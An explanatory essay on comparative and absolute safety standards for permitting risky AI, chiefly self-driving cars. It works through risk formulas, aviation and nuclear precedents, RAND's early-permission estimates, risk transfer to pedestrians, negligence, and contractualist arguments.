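# Safer than humans or safe enough: comparative and absolute standards for deploying risky AI

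## What is the difference between a comparative and an absolute safety standard?

Governments have to decide when to allow AI systems that can injure or kill people when they fail. They can choose between two kinds of rule. A *comparative standard* permits a system once it causes less harm than a stated baseline, usually the people who do the same work. An *absolute standard* permits a system only once its risk is below a fixed limit, however much harm the alternative causes. Researchers have studied this choice longest for self-driving cars, but it also arises for medical AI, for models that might help someone cause a catastrophe, and for AI agents, which pursue tasks by taking actions themselves.

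Suppose a company asks a state for a permit to run driverless taxis. Human drivers in the state kill 1 person per 100 million miles, and the best evidence suggests the taxis would kill 0.7. An official who applies a comparative standard grants the permit, because a mile in a taxi is safer on average than a mile with a human driver. If state law instead sets an absolute limit of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, the official has to refuse the same taxis, even though their would-be passengers will meanwhile travel with human drivers, who are more dangerous on average.

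### Rates, baselines and limits

Engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from international safety standards and applies it to automated driving. In everyday speech, people use the word more loosely. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a steeplechaser approaching a high fence. People call the jump risky because a fall would be nasty, even if the horse will probably clear it. The report also says that a single number can never express a risk fully, because probability and consequence are separate things.

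The probability is usually expressed as a *failure rate*, which is the number of harmful events divided by the *exposure*. Exposure is the amount of activity over which the events were counted, such as miles, flight hours, patients or an AI agent's actions. The unit can affect how safe something looks. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that airline accident statistics are given per million flights, per million departures or per million flight hours. A fleet that flies long routes will look safer per hour than per flight.

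The *human baseline* is the failure rate of people doing the same task. If R is the system's failure rate and H is the human baseline, the comparative standard is:

R ≤ (1 − A) × H

A is the improvement that the rule-maker demands. If A is zero, the system only has to match people, and if A is 0.2, it must fail at least 20% less often than they do. For road vehicles, this standard is called *positive risk balance*. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a statistical demonstration that the automated system outperforms human drivers.

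The absolute standard is:

R ≤ L

An absolute standard sets a fixed limit on risk, while a comparative standard depends on the human rate, which can change. The death rate on American roads fell from 3.4 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.1 in 2010. An automated car with a rate of 2 would have passed a comparative test in 1975 and failed it in 2010, even though its own rate was the same. Under a fixed limit, its result would have been the same in both years.

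For a long time, carmakers did not have to specify a number for either standard. Salem and colleagues point out that as long as a person could overrule a driver-assistance system, the driver's ability served as an unstated reference for how much risk was acceptable. A driverless car has no such reference, and they found no agreed level of reasonable risk to replace it.

### A cap on total harm

Neither inequality limits how many people die, because a rate leaves out how much the system operates. A third form of rule does limit it:

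R × E × S ≤ C

E is the exposure over some period, such as a year. S is the average harm per event, and C is the most harm that the rule-maker will accept over that period.

A system can meet a comparative standard and a fixed limit on its rate of harm but still exceed a cap on total harm. Suppose the taxi company improves its cars until they kill 0.4 people per 100 million miles. They then meet both the state's comparative threshold of 0.8, a 20% improvement on human drivers, and its fixed limit of 0.5. But the state also caps deaths from driverless taxis at 10 a year. (Each death counts as one event, so S is 1.) If the fleet drives 1 billion miles a year, the expected toll is 4 deaths. If it drives 5 billion miles at the same death rate, the expected toll is 20, which exceeds the cap.

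Whether the cap does any good depends on how many of the taxis' miles replaced human driving. If all 5 billion did, the taxis prevented 30 of the 50 deaths human drivers would have caused, and enforcing the cap would increase deaths. But cheap taxis also lead people to take extra trips. If the taxis replaced only 1 billion human miles and the other 4 billion came from trips nobody would otherwise have made, deaths doubled from 10 to 20. At these rates, total deaths rise once the fleet drives more than 2.5 miles for every human mile it replaces.

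HSE ran into the same problem with nuclear power. Any reactor in a national programme could have an accident, so what mattered was the total risk from the "whole family of plants". In 1988 HSE in effect proposed a cap on that total, saying that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. In 1992 it still thought that there was clearly some maximum number of reactors, but it found that number difficult or impossible to specify, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and proposals for new stations would arrive one at a time. It settled for a limit on each plant instead. A regulator that licenses AI systems one by one is in much the same position.

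### Older engineering rules: GAMAB and ALARP

Long before anyone wanted to license an AI system, transport engineers had a comparative standard called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). It requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing one. On the railways, according to Global Railway Review, engineers can compare a new system with an equivalent one already in service. If they have neither a suitable comparison nor established rules to follow, they estimate the risk explicitly. They may then apply fixed upper limits to the rate of technical failures with critical or catastrophic consequences.

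GAMAB works well when the reference system does not change. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release becomes the baseline for the next, risk can build up across the industry even though each comparison looks harmless.

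ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", fits neither category because it compares a safeguard's benefit with its cost. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the next safeguard is not worth its cost. British law heavily favours safety in this comparison, allowing an operator to decline a safeguard only if the cost is in *gross disproportion* to the risk it would remove (Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024). Neither the courts nor ONR have a formula for "gross". ONR's starting point for high risks is a factor of 10, which comes from evidence to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. On that factor, an operator would have to install a safeguard that averts £1 million of harm unless it cost more than about £10 million.

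ALARP can therefore require further improvements to a system that is already safer than humans and meets a fixed limit. On its own, however, it would let a very dangerous plant keep running if no affordable improvement existed. British regulators address this by combining ALARP with numerical limits on risk.

### Where the fixed limits come from

The question "how safe is safe enough?" goes back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) credits him with the first formal frameworks for analysing the risks of nuclear technologies. Starr held that scientists can measure a risk, but that whether to accept it depends on public attitudes and values. He therefore based his proposed limits for nuclear power on risks that people already lived with. The ceiling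 was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, about equal to the normally accepted risks of routine living. The design target was 1 in 100 million, roughly a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

HSE reached the same limit by different reasoning. It estimated that the most dangerous work ordinarily accepted by any substantial group of British workers carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, and it reasoned that a member of the public should bear at most a tenth of that risk from any one industrial plant. It therefore considered a risk above 1 in 10,000 per year unacceptable. That limit happened to equal the average Briton's chance of dying in traffic. HSE called a risk broadly acceptable if it was below 1 in a million per year, about the chance of being electrocuted at home. Operators had to show that any risk between these two limits was as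 low as reasonably practicable. HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per year for new nuclear stations. ONR still uses the three zones, but its numerical targets are guidance for inspectors rather than law, except for the legal limits on radiation doses.

Aviation has the best-known limit. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each *catastrophic failure condition* should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Such a condition is an equipment failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A less severe failure, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers, may occur about once in 10 million flight hours.

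The one-in-a-billion figure originated in Britain with Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems. That gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. The authority then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different account, in which systems were causing four accidents per 10 million hours and the target of one was a deliberate improvement on that record.

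On either account, the limit came from a comparison with past accidents, as the nuclear limits came from comparisons with mining and traffic. The limits became absolute when regulators stopped updating the comparisons. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. But it does not treat meeting those values as sufficient. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, and it warns that its probabilities are not goals for the accident rate.

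None of these comparisons measured a machine against a person doing the same job. Khlaaf and Myers West note that Starr and other writers on risk could not make that comparison, because human labour could not replace a reactor. They argue that assessments of military AI should also leave out human performance, because AI systems fail in unpredictable ways that people do not. This is a good reason not to rely on a human baseline alone, but a weaker reason to ignore one where people are the alternative, as they are in driving.

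### Two cases where the standards disagree

Road and air figures show how much the two standards can differ. In 2013, driving in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, the rate that Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* used for human drivers. The rate later rose, then fell back to 1.10 in 2025, according to the official preliminary estimate cited in The Crash Report's *America’s Death Rate Is 1.10. The Cars Say It Should Be 0.75*. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 100 million miles take about 3.3 million hours, so the 2013 rate is roughly 3 deaths per 10 million hours, some 300 times aviation's one in a billion per hour.

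The two figures count different things. The road figure counts deaths from every cause, while the aviation figure covers one type of equipment failure, which might kill hundreds of people at once, and excludes pilot error. The gap shrinks from 300 to about 3 if the road figure is compared with the original allowance for all of an aircraft's systems, one accident per 10 million hours. The factor of 300 therefore doesn't measure how much safer flying is than driving, but it does indicate what would happen if a regulator applied aviation's number to the roads.

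An automated car that killed half as many people as human drivers do would meet any comparative standard that requires a reduction in deaths of up to 50%. But its death rate would still be about 160 times the aviation-style limit. That limit allows about one death per 30 billion miles, a rate too low for test driving to realistically confirm before the car goes on sale.

An AI system can also meet an absolute standard but fail a comparative one if the people it would replace are very reliable. Suppose the human operators of a chemical works expose each of 200,000 neighbours to a 1 in 10 million chance of death per year, and the company wants to replace them with an AI system that would raise the chance to 5 in 10 million. The new risk is half of HSE's broadly acceptable level, so the system passes the fixed limit. But it is five times as dangerous as the operators, with one expected death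 every 10 years instead of one every 50, so any comparative standard would rule it out. ALARP might rule it out as well. The duty that ONR describes applies even to risks in the lowest zone, so the company would have to show that the cost of keeping its operators was grossly disproportionate to the deaths they would prevent.

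## What is gained by permitting a system that is only slightly safer than people?

Permitting a system that is only slightly safer than people gains very little at first. If driverless cars are 10% safer than human drivers and cover 10% of driving, they prevent 1% of road deaths. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to the federal figures in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, so the cars would save about 370 lives a year. The case for permitting them that early depends mostly on later gains, as the cars improve with use and people gradually stop driving themselves.

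### The RAND estimate

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND tried to count the lives at stake in three possible US policies on automated cars. The most permissive lets consumers use the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The other two make consumers wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer, which some people might consider nearly perfect.

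The model behind the comparison is simple. In essence, it estimates each year's deaths as:

deaths = (human miles × H) + (automated miles × R)

H and R are again the human and automated rates, here in deaths per mile. The model then compares the total with the total in a future without automated cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the inputs the user has to supply: how fast driving grows, whether ordinary cars get safer, how soon and how far automated cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road can receive improvements. The model works out what follows from these inputs but doesn't predict them.

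Kalra and Groves assumed that adoption would take decades and that the cars would get better with use, because their software improves with exposure to different roads, weather and traffic. A large fleet gathers this experience much faster than a small one. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, had pointed out that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover a distance that 10,000 cars would cover in six weeks.

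The report covers 500 scenarios with different assumptions. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of them. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. The totals were comparable at best, and at worst waiting led to over half a million more deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) puts the benefit of early permission at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, though the report's highest short-term figures also reached hundreds of thousands.

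RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares scenarios for introducing self-driving cars in the United States. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Adoption is faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

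RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car. It said that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

### Which assumption drives the result

A simplified version of these two scenarios shows where the difference comes from. It assumes that adoption and safety both rise in a straight line, and that without automated cars the same number of people would die on the roads every year. As in RAND's scenarios, the cars take 40 years to reach 80% of miles under early permission and 30 years under the strict policy. The table measures the lives saved by 2070 in years of road deaths, so a figure of 2 means as many lives as would otherwise be lost in two years.

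| Policy | Cars go on sale | Cars become 90% safer | Saved by 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early permission | 2020 | 2035 | 21.0 |
| Strict, and waiting slows learning | 2040 | 2040 | 10.8 |
| Strict, but waiting does not slow learning | 2035 | 2035 | 14.4 |
| Strict, with rapid learning from tests alone | 2025 | 2025 | 21.6 |

The top two rows match RAND's scenarios, and the ratio between them is close to RAND's 1.1 million to 580,000. Early permission prevents 21 years' worth of deaths, but only 1.4 years' worth come before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Cars that are only slightly safer than people therefore save few lives themselves. Most of the benefit comes decades later, from much better cars that are already in wide use.

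Slower learning explains only about a third of the difference between the two policies. Even if the cars became 90% safer by 2035 without any customers, waiting would still add 6.6 years' worth of deaths, because people would start switching 15 years later. But if developers could make the cars 90% safer in five years by testing alone, the strict policy would prevent slightly more deaths than early permission with equally rapid learning (21.5 years' worth), because buyers adopt the safer cars faster.

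RAND's result therefore depends on the assumption that cars cannot improve quickly until many people use them, so a strict rule means a long wait. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that the strict policies could match the permissive one if safety improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but they judged that implausible.

Some later evidence counts against them. By September 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 127 million miles without human drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts the cars' risk of a serious crash 80% to 90% below that of people. Some researchers dispute this, but if it is roughly right, Waymo achieved most of the improvement RAND had in mind with very little deployment. Its total was about 0.004% of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

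The improvement took years, however, since Google had started the project in 2009. Waymo also drove those miles on public roads, so its record does not prove it could have done as well under a rule that kept driverless cars off public roads until they were nearly perfect. But it suggests that a fairly small fleet can provide much of the learning. A regulator might therefore get most of this benefit without letting every car that is 10% safer go on general sale.

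In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) reach a similar conclusion from economic theory. They distinguish learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting, which comes with time because some side effects show up only after several years, however many units are in use. In their model, a company decides how fast to expand a technology that might prove harmful, and it cannot reverse the expansion. The company may gain more than society does if things go well, or suffer less if they go badly.

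They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the company knows privately, by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it does so because it expects to learn something worth waiting for, and society benefits from that caution too. The argument is weaker for cars than for a technology that nobody can withdraw, because a regulator can order cars off the road.

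Adoption is the other doubtful input. When Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed Americans for *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), only 11% said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. However, the blog post *Rand's AV Study* (2017), whose author disclaims any expertise in modelling, argues that RAND was too pessimistic and questions its assumptions that the cars would take decades to spread and would learn slowly. Revising these two assumptions would push the result in opposite directions, because faster adoption increases the harm from each year of waiting, while faster learning in tests shortens the wait.

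### The moral argument for early permission

Mark Rosekind, then the chief American road safety regulator, put the moral case in 2016 by asking how many lives the country might lose while it waited for perfect cars. The argument behind his question has three steps:

1. Refusing to permit a safer substitute leaves avoidable deaths in place.
2. Those deaths matter as much as the deaths that the machine would cause.
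3. Delay therefore costs lives on balance, and whoever wants it has to justify it.

The first step is a factual claim, and it holds only if automated cars replace more dangerous driving. As with the taxi fleet in the earlier example, extra trips can cancel the gain, and the cars will also travel empty between passengers. Zipper (2026) calculates in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that if automated cars did all the driving and were 20% safer, but total driving rose by 30%, crashes would increase by 4%. If the cars were only 10% safer, one extra mile for every nine replaced would cancel the gain, because each replaced mile saves a tenth of a human mile's risk and each extra mile adds nine-tenths. If they were 90% safer, it would take nine extra miles for every one replaced.

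Zipper also argues that governments can prevent road deaths without automated cars, using cheaper measures such as speed cameras, smaller vehicles and devices that stop drivers from speeding. The Argument replies that these measures are no reason to ban robotaxis, which cost taxpayers nothing. A city can install speed cameras and also permit Waymo. Zipper accepts this, but fears that politicians will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular measures. If he is right, early permission could lead to deaths that those measures would have prevented, although he does not estimate how many.

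The second step is hard to deny from the victim's point of view, because someone killed by a drunk driver has lost as much as someone killed by a software fault. But many philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. On this view, an official who permits a car that then kills someone may have done something worse than one who refuses to permit it and lets human drivers keep killing people.

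The distinction does not fit licensing very well. A state that refuses a permit uses the law to stop a company from offering a safer car and passengers from choosing it. This is more like blocking a rescue than failing to attempt one, and most people would judge blocking it more harshly. The state also licenses human drivers, so whichever way it decides, it permits driving that will kill people.

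The distinction has more force against the company, because its cars will kill some people who would have survived if humans had kept driving, even if they save a larger number. A critic might compare this to killing one patient to save five others with the organs, which a surgeon may not do. But the surgeon picks out a victim who gains nothing, whereas a safer car can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be hit, which gives each person a reason to accept it. This defence fails if the cars make some people less safe. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which fewer people die in vehicles but more cyclists are killed.

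Anyone who still thinks that deaths caused by machines are worse has to decide how much worse. Suppose that one such death counts as much as *w* deaths caused by human drivers. If the car is safer than people by a fraction A, permission is justified when:

w × (1 − A) ≤ 1, or A ≥ 1 − 1/w

If a death caused by the machine counts twice as much as one caused by a human driver, the car has to be at least 50% safer than people. To insist on a car that is 90% safer for this reason alone, a person would have to count one death caused by a machine as heavily as ten caused by people, which is hard to defend. But if the car is only 10% safer, counting machine-caused deaths more than about 1.1 times as heavily is enough to refuse it. Even a mild belief that causing harm is worse than allowing it therefore rules out a car that is only slightly safer, at least if the official considers only the deaths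 that the current version causes and prevents.

The third step only shifts the burden of proof. A delay could still be justified if the company's evidence is too weak to show that the car is safer at all, or if the car is unfair to some road users or negligently designed. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* calls the harm done by delay perhaps the strongest argument against spending time on the ethics of automated cars. It replies that this argument assumes saving the most lives is all that matters, and that even someone who accepts this assumption should want the cars to behave acceptably, because otherwise the public will not trust them.

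### How a scandal could cancel the gain

Kalra and Groves did not fully endorse the most permissive policy, although it performed best in their simulations. They concluded that a standard between 10% safer than people and nearly perfect might save the most lives. Kalra's reason was that a major backlash to a single crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. Their model does not produce such a backlash because the user sets the pace of adoption in advance.

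A simple calculation shows how much a backlash could matter. Suppose that early cars are 10% safer than people and cover 10% of driving for ten years. They save:

0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1 of one year's road deaths

At the 2025 toll, that is about 3,700 lives. Now suppose that one of these cars causes a scandal, and the scandal delays later cars that are 90% safer and would cover half of driving. Each year of delay costs:

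0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of one year's road deaths

That is about 16,500 lives. The delay cancels the whole gain once it lasts 0.22 years (0.1 ÷ 0.45), or less than three months.

A scandal is not certain. If early permission creates a 5% chance of a two-year delay, the expected delay is 0.1 years and early permission is still better than waiting, but this is no longer true if the chance is above 11%.

This calculation leaves out faster learning, which can reverse the answer. In RAND's two scenarios, cars that are 90% safer arrive in 2035 under early permission and in 2040 under the strict rule. If early use brings the better cars forward by those five years, it prevents another 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 years' worth of deaths. The total gain rises from 0.1 to 2.35 years' worth, or about 86,000 lives. A scandal would then have to delay the better cars by more than five years to cancel the gain. If early use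 brings them forward by only three months, a six-month delay is enough to cancel it.

A scandal in the first year could take the early cars off the road before developers had learned much from them, so the country would suffer the delay without the faster progress that was supposed to outweigh it.

A thin safety margin also makes a scandal more likely. In the example, the early cars would cause about 3,300 deaths a year and save about 370 lives. For every life saved, newspapers could blame a machine for about nine deaths, and nobody could identify the people who had been saved. Cars that are 90% safer would save nine lives for every death they caused.

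*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) builds this kind of reaction into an economic model, in which automated cars lose market share as their crashes do more harm. In the model, a law that punishes automated cars more heavily than human drivers can speed up adoption, because manufacturers take more care and public concern falls. But the model assumes that crashes put people off and does not measure how strongly, so a regulator cannot use it to decide how strict to be.

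The best-known scandal so far did less damage to the industry than Kalra feared. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the kerb. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash and fined it. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, but Waymo kept expanding. The public and the regulators seem to have treated the crash largely as Cruise's failure, and Cruise's dishonesty may have made that easier. They might react differently if an honest company had a similar crash, because people would have more reason to blame the technology.

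## Why might being safer than people not be enough?

A scandal does damage only if the public or its officials react to it, but other objections to the comparative standard would hold even if nobody reacted. They concern who gets hurt and whether someone should have prevented it. The fullest list is in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), by Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. They agree that automated cars should do less harm than human drivers, but this is only one of six conditions they say a car must meet. They often argue from what the public would accept, though most of their conditions can be defended without appealing to public opinion.

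### Comparing like with like

A positive risk balance means little unless the comparison is fair. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated car that drives on empty city streets in good weather. Its maker compares it with the average human driver, who has a 12-year-old car, drives through snow and on dangerous rural roads, and is sometimes drunk. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest.

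Even on the same roads, a comparison can be misleading if the cars have different safety equipment. Suppose ordinary cars kill 1 person per 100 million miles, and new cars with automatic emergency braking kill 0.8 when people drive them and 0.9 when a computer does. The automated car is 10% safer than the ordinary one, but only because of its braking system. The computer drives it less safely than people do. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite Goodall's estimate that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

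Someone who trades an old car for the automated one is still safer, whichever part is responsible. But a state that required the brakes and kept human drivers would save twice as many lives per mile. The fair baseline is therefore the best alternative the state could realistically bring about, which may be safer than the cars now on the road.

### Risk transfer

Total harm can fall while harm to some group rises, which is known as *risk transfer*. Suppose that 100 people a year die on a region's roads, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. After automated cars replace human drivers, 70 people die each year, 40 in cars and 30 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 30, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half. Koopman and Widen oppose shifting risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups in this way, and they cite a European Commission report against increasing harm to any category of road user.

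Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a harsher example, in which wealthy passengers never die in robotaxis but the cars triple the risk to pedestrians who cannot afford to ride in them. Since 7,522 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, that would mean about 22,600 pedestrian deaths a year, though total road deaths would still be far below today's.

The best reply is that "pedestrians" and "passengers" are mostly the same people. Suppose that the region has 10 million inhabitants, who all walk equally often, and that 8 million of them also travel by car. Their yearly risks of death are then:

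| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who walk and ride | 12 in a million | 8 in a million |
| People who only walk | 2 in a million | 3 in a million |

Eight of the ten extra pedestrian deaths each year are among people who also travel by car, and their total risk has fallen by a third. The people who are worse off overall are the 2 million who never travel by car, among whom there are two more deaths each year.

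This weakens the objection, but those 2 million people still bear a new risk for other people's benefit. If engineers can improve how the cars detect pedestrians, a regulator can require that before the fleet grows. If they cannot, refusing the cars would lose 30 lives a year to prevent two deaths among non-riders, which is a strong reason not to ban every transfer of risk. Such a ban would also need a list of protected groups drawn up in advance, because anyone who divides road users finely enough will find a group whose deaths went up by chance.

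### Negligent driving

Koopman and Widen's third condition comes from the law. In the United States, courts generally treat a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse as negligent, under a rule called *negligence per se*. If a driver runs a red light and kills someone, 40 years of perfect driving may reduce the penalty, but the driver is still guilty. Similarly, saving 1,000 lives does not give anyone the right to kill one person. Koopman and Widen conclude that when a computer driver runs a red light and causes a crash, its manufacturer should be held responsible as a human driver would be, even if the computer halves the death rate.

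Koopman and Widen also want the computer to drive defensively. If robotaxis braked for no visible reason, other cars might hit them from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers. The law would usually blame the car behind, so the company could report that its robotaxis were not at fault. Koopman and Widen would therefore require fewer total crashes than human drivers have, as well as fewer at-fault crashes.

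But liability and permission are separate decisions. States license human drivers knowing that some will run red lights, and courts deal with those who do. A state could treat automated cars the same way, permitting them because their average safety record is good and making the manufacturer pay for each negligent crash. If this reply is right, the negligence argument applies to what courts should do after a crash and gives regulators no reason to keep the cars off the road.

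The reply works for occasional lapses but not for negligence that the company has built in. In 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars whose software let them roll through stop signs. Every car running software like that keeps breaking the law until someone changes the software. A state would take away the licence of a person who drove like that, however few people they had hurt.

### Standards, defects and fairness

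Koopman and Widen's fourth condition is that companies follow the industry's own safety standards, which American law does not require of carmakers. These standards call for a systematic search for hazards and ways to reduce them, but don't prescribe any particular technology. Following a procedure does not prove that a car is safe, which is a better objection to the standards than the common complaint from companies that they stifle innovation. But a new car has no long record to prove its safety either, and each software update makes the old record a less reliable guide. Until a car has been driven enough miles, how carefully the company built it is some of the best evidence available.

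The next condition concerns particular dangers. American regulators look for *absence of unreasonable risk*, which means that the remaining risk is acceptable by society's standards, given factors such as how useful the product is and whether a safer design is feasible. In practice they order recalls for specific faults, such as a rear-view camera that takes too long to turn on. A good average safety record doesn't excuse such a fault, because the company could fix it and keep the average. But a test that looks for specific faults can miss a general decline in safety. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an 18-year-old. The cars would pass because they had no particular fault to recall, even though the roads had become more dangerous. A regulator therefore needs to compare averages too.

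Finally, Koopman and Widen ask who bears the burden of development. If companies test prototypes in poor neighbourhoods, injured residents are likely to receive less compensation than people elsewhere would. Companies can also let the nearest human take the blame, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was reportedly distracted by a phone. Investigators found serious deficiencies in Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who got probation. These are good reasons to change where companies test and whom the law holds responsible, but weaker reasons to refuse a car that is already safe, since a state can address them through permit conditions.

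### Justifying a risk to each person

Risk transfer raises an older problem in moral philosophy, known as the *separateness of persons*. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because they also get the benefit. When a pedestrian dies so that two passengers can live, the person who bears the loss gets none of the gain. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Equality versus Priority*, treat respect for this separateness as a key requirement of distributive justice.

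*Contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, accounts for this by not adding up different people's interests. An action is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection wins. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates this with a choice between killing a man called Bob and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Bob's objection to dying is stronger than any one person's objection to discomfort, so contractualism requires sparing him, however many people would be uncomfortable.

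Risk complicates this, because almost everything people do might kill someone. Endörfer discusses air travel over people who never fly, each of whom has a one in a million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris. *Ex ante* contractualists judge the policy by each person's prospects beforehand, and they allow the flights because such a tiny risk is a weak objection. *Ex post* contractualists judge it by the outcomes they expect. With 10 million people under the flight paths, someone will almost certainly be seriously injured, and that person's objection outweighs any one passenger's interest in flying. *Ex post* contractualists would therefore have to ban air travel, which Endörfer finds hard to believe. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, sees a dilemma between the *ex post* view, which rules out most public policy, and the *ex ante* view, which makes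 it unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Automated cars are easier to justify than the flights, because refusing them also leads to deaths. In the region with 70 deaths, permitting the cars adds 1 in a million to the yearly risk of someone who only walks, while refusing them adds 4 in a million to the risk of someone who also rides. An ex ante contractualist would therefore permit the cars, even though this transfers risk to walkers. Ex post, some walker who would otherwise have lived will die if the cars are permitted, as will some rider if they are refused. Their objections are equally strong, and contractualists disagree about whether such a tie may be broken by counting the people on each side. If the cars offered only cheaper trips and saved nobody, the case would be just like air travel, and the ex post objection would apply in full.

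Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance. In one example, a virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would work perfectly for 999,000 but fail for the 1,000 who carry a certain gene. If doctors know which children carry the gene, the ex ante view forbids the second vaccine, because those children have no chance of being saved by it. But if a computer failure has wiped the test results, the view allows it, because each child now has a 99.9% chance. Rüger cannot see why losing the test results should matter morally.

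The same problem could arise with a car whose sensors fail to detect some kinds of wheelchair. The flaw looks like a small risk spread over everybody until someone tests for it and finds that it is a large risk to known people. A company should not be able to make its car easier to justify by choosing not to test. Johann Frick, who developed the version of the ex ante view that Rüger attacks, defends going ahead without the information when getting it would be very expensive. He therefore need not excuse a company that skips a cheap test.

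Scanlon moved from the ex post view to the ex ante one, partly because of Frick's work. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen counts both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. Bognar, writing about pandemic lockdowns in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, argues against using contractualism for public trade-offs of this kind at all.

Endörfer's own solution is compensation. He argues that the ex ante view can justify paying victims only for the risk they bore, which is one dollar for a one in a million risk of a $1 million injury. The ex post view can permit a dangerous but useful activity if victims are compensated for the harm they actually suffer. This fits Koopman and Widen's demand that manufacturers answer for individual crashes, although no payment can compensate someone who has died.

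### Does a positive risk balance trade lives?

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) would license automated cars only if they do less harm than human drivers. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. These rules seem to conflict, since an official who applies the first appears to accept some deaths to prevent more.

The prohibition follows a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. The commission distinguishes this from programming a car to reduce casualties, because nobody knows in advance who the car's victims will be. The plane contains real people whom the state can identify, as a commission member explained in TUM's interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. For the same reason, a safer car differs from a surgeon who kills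 one patient to save five. The commission compares programming a car this way to compulsory vaccination, which also harms a few people whom nobody can name beforehand.

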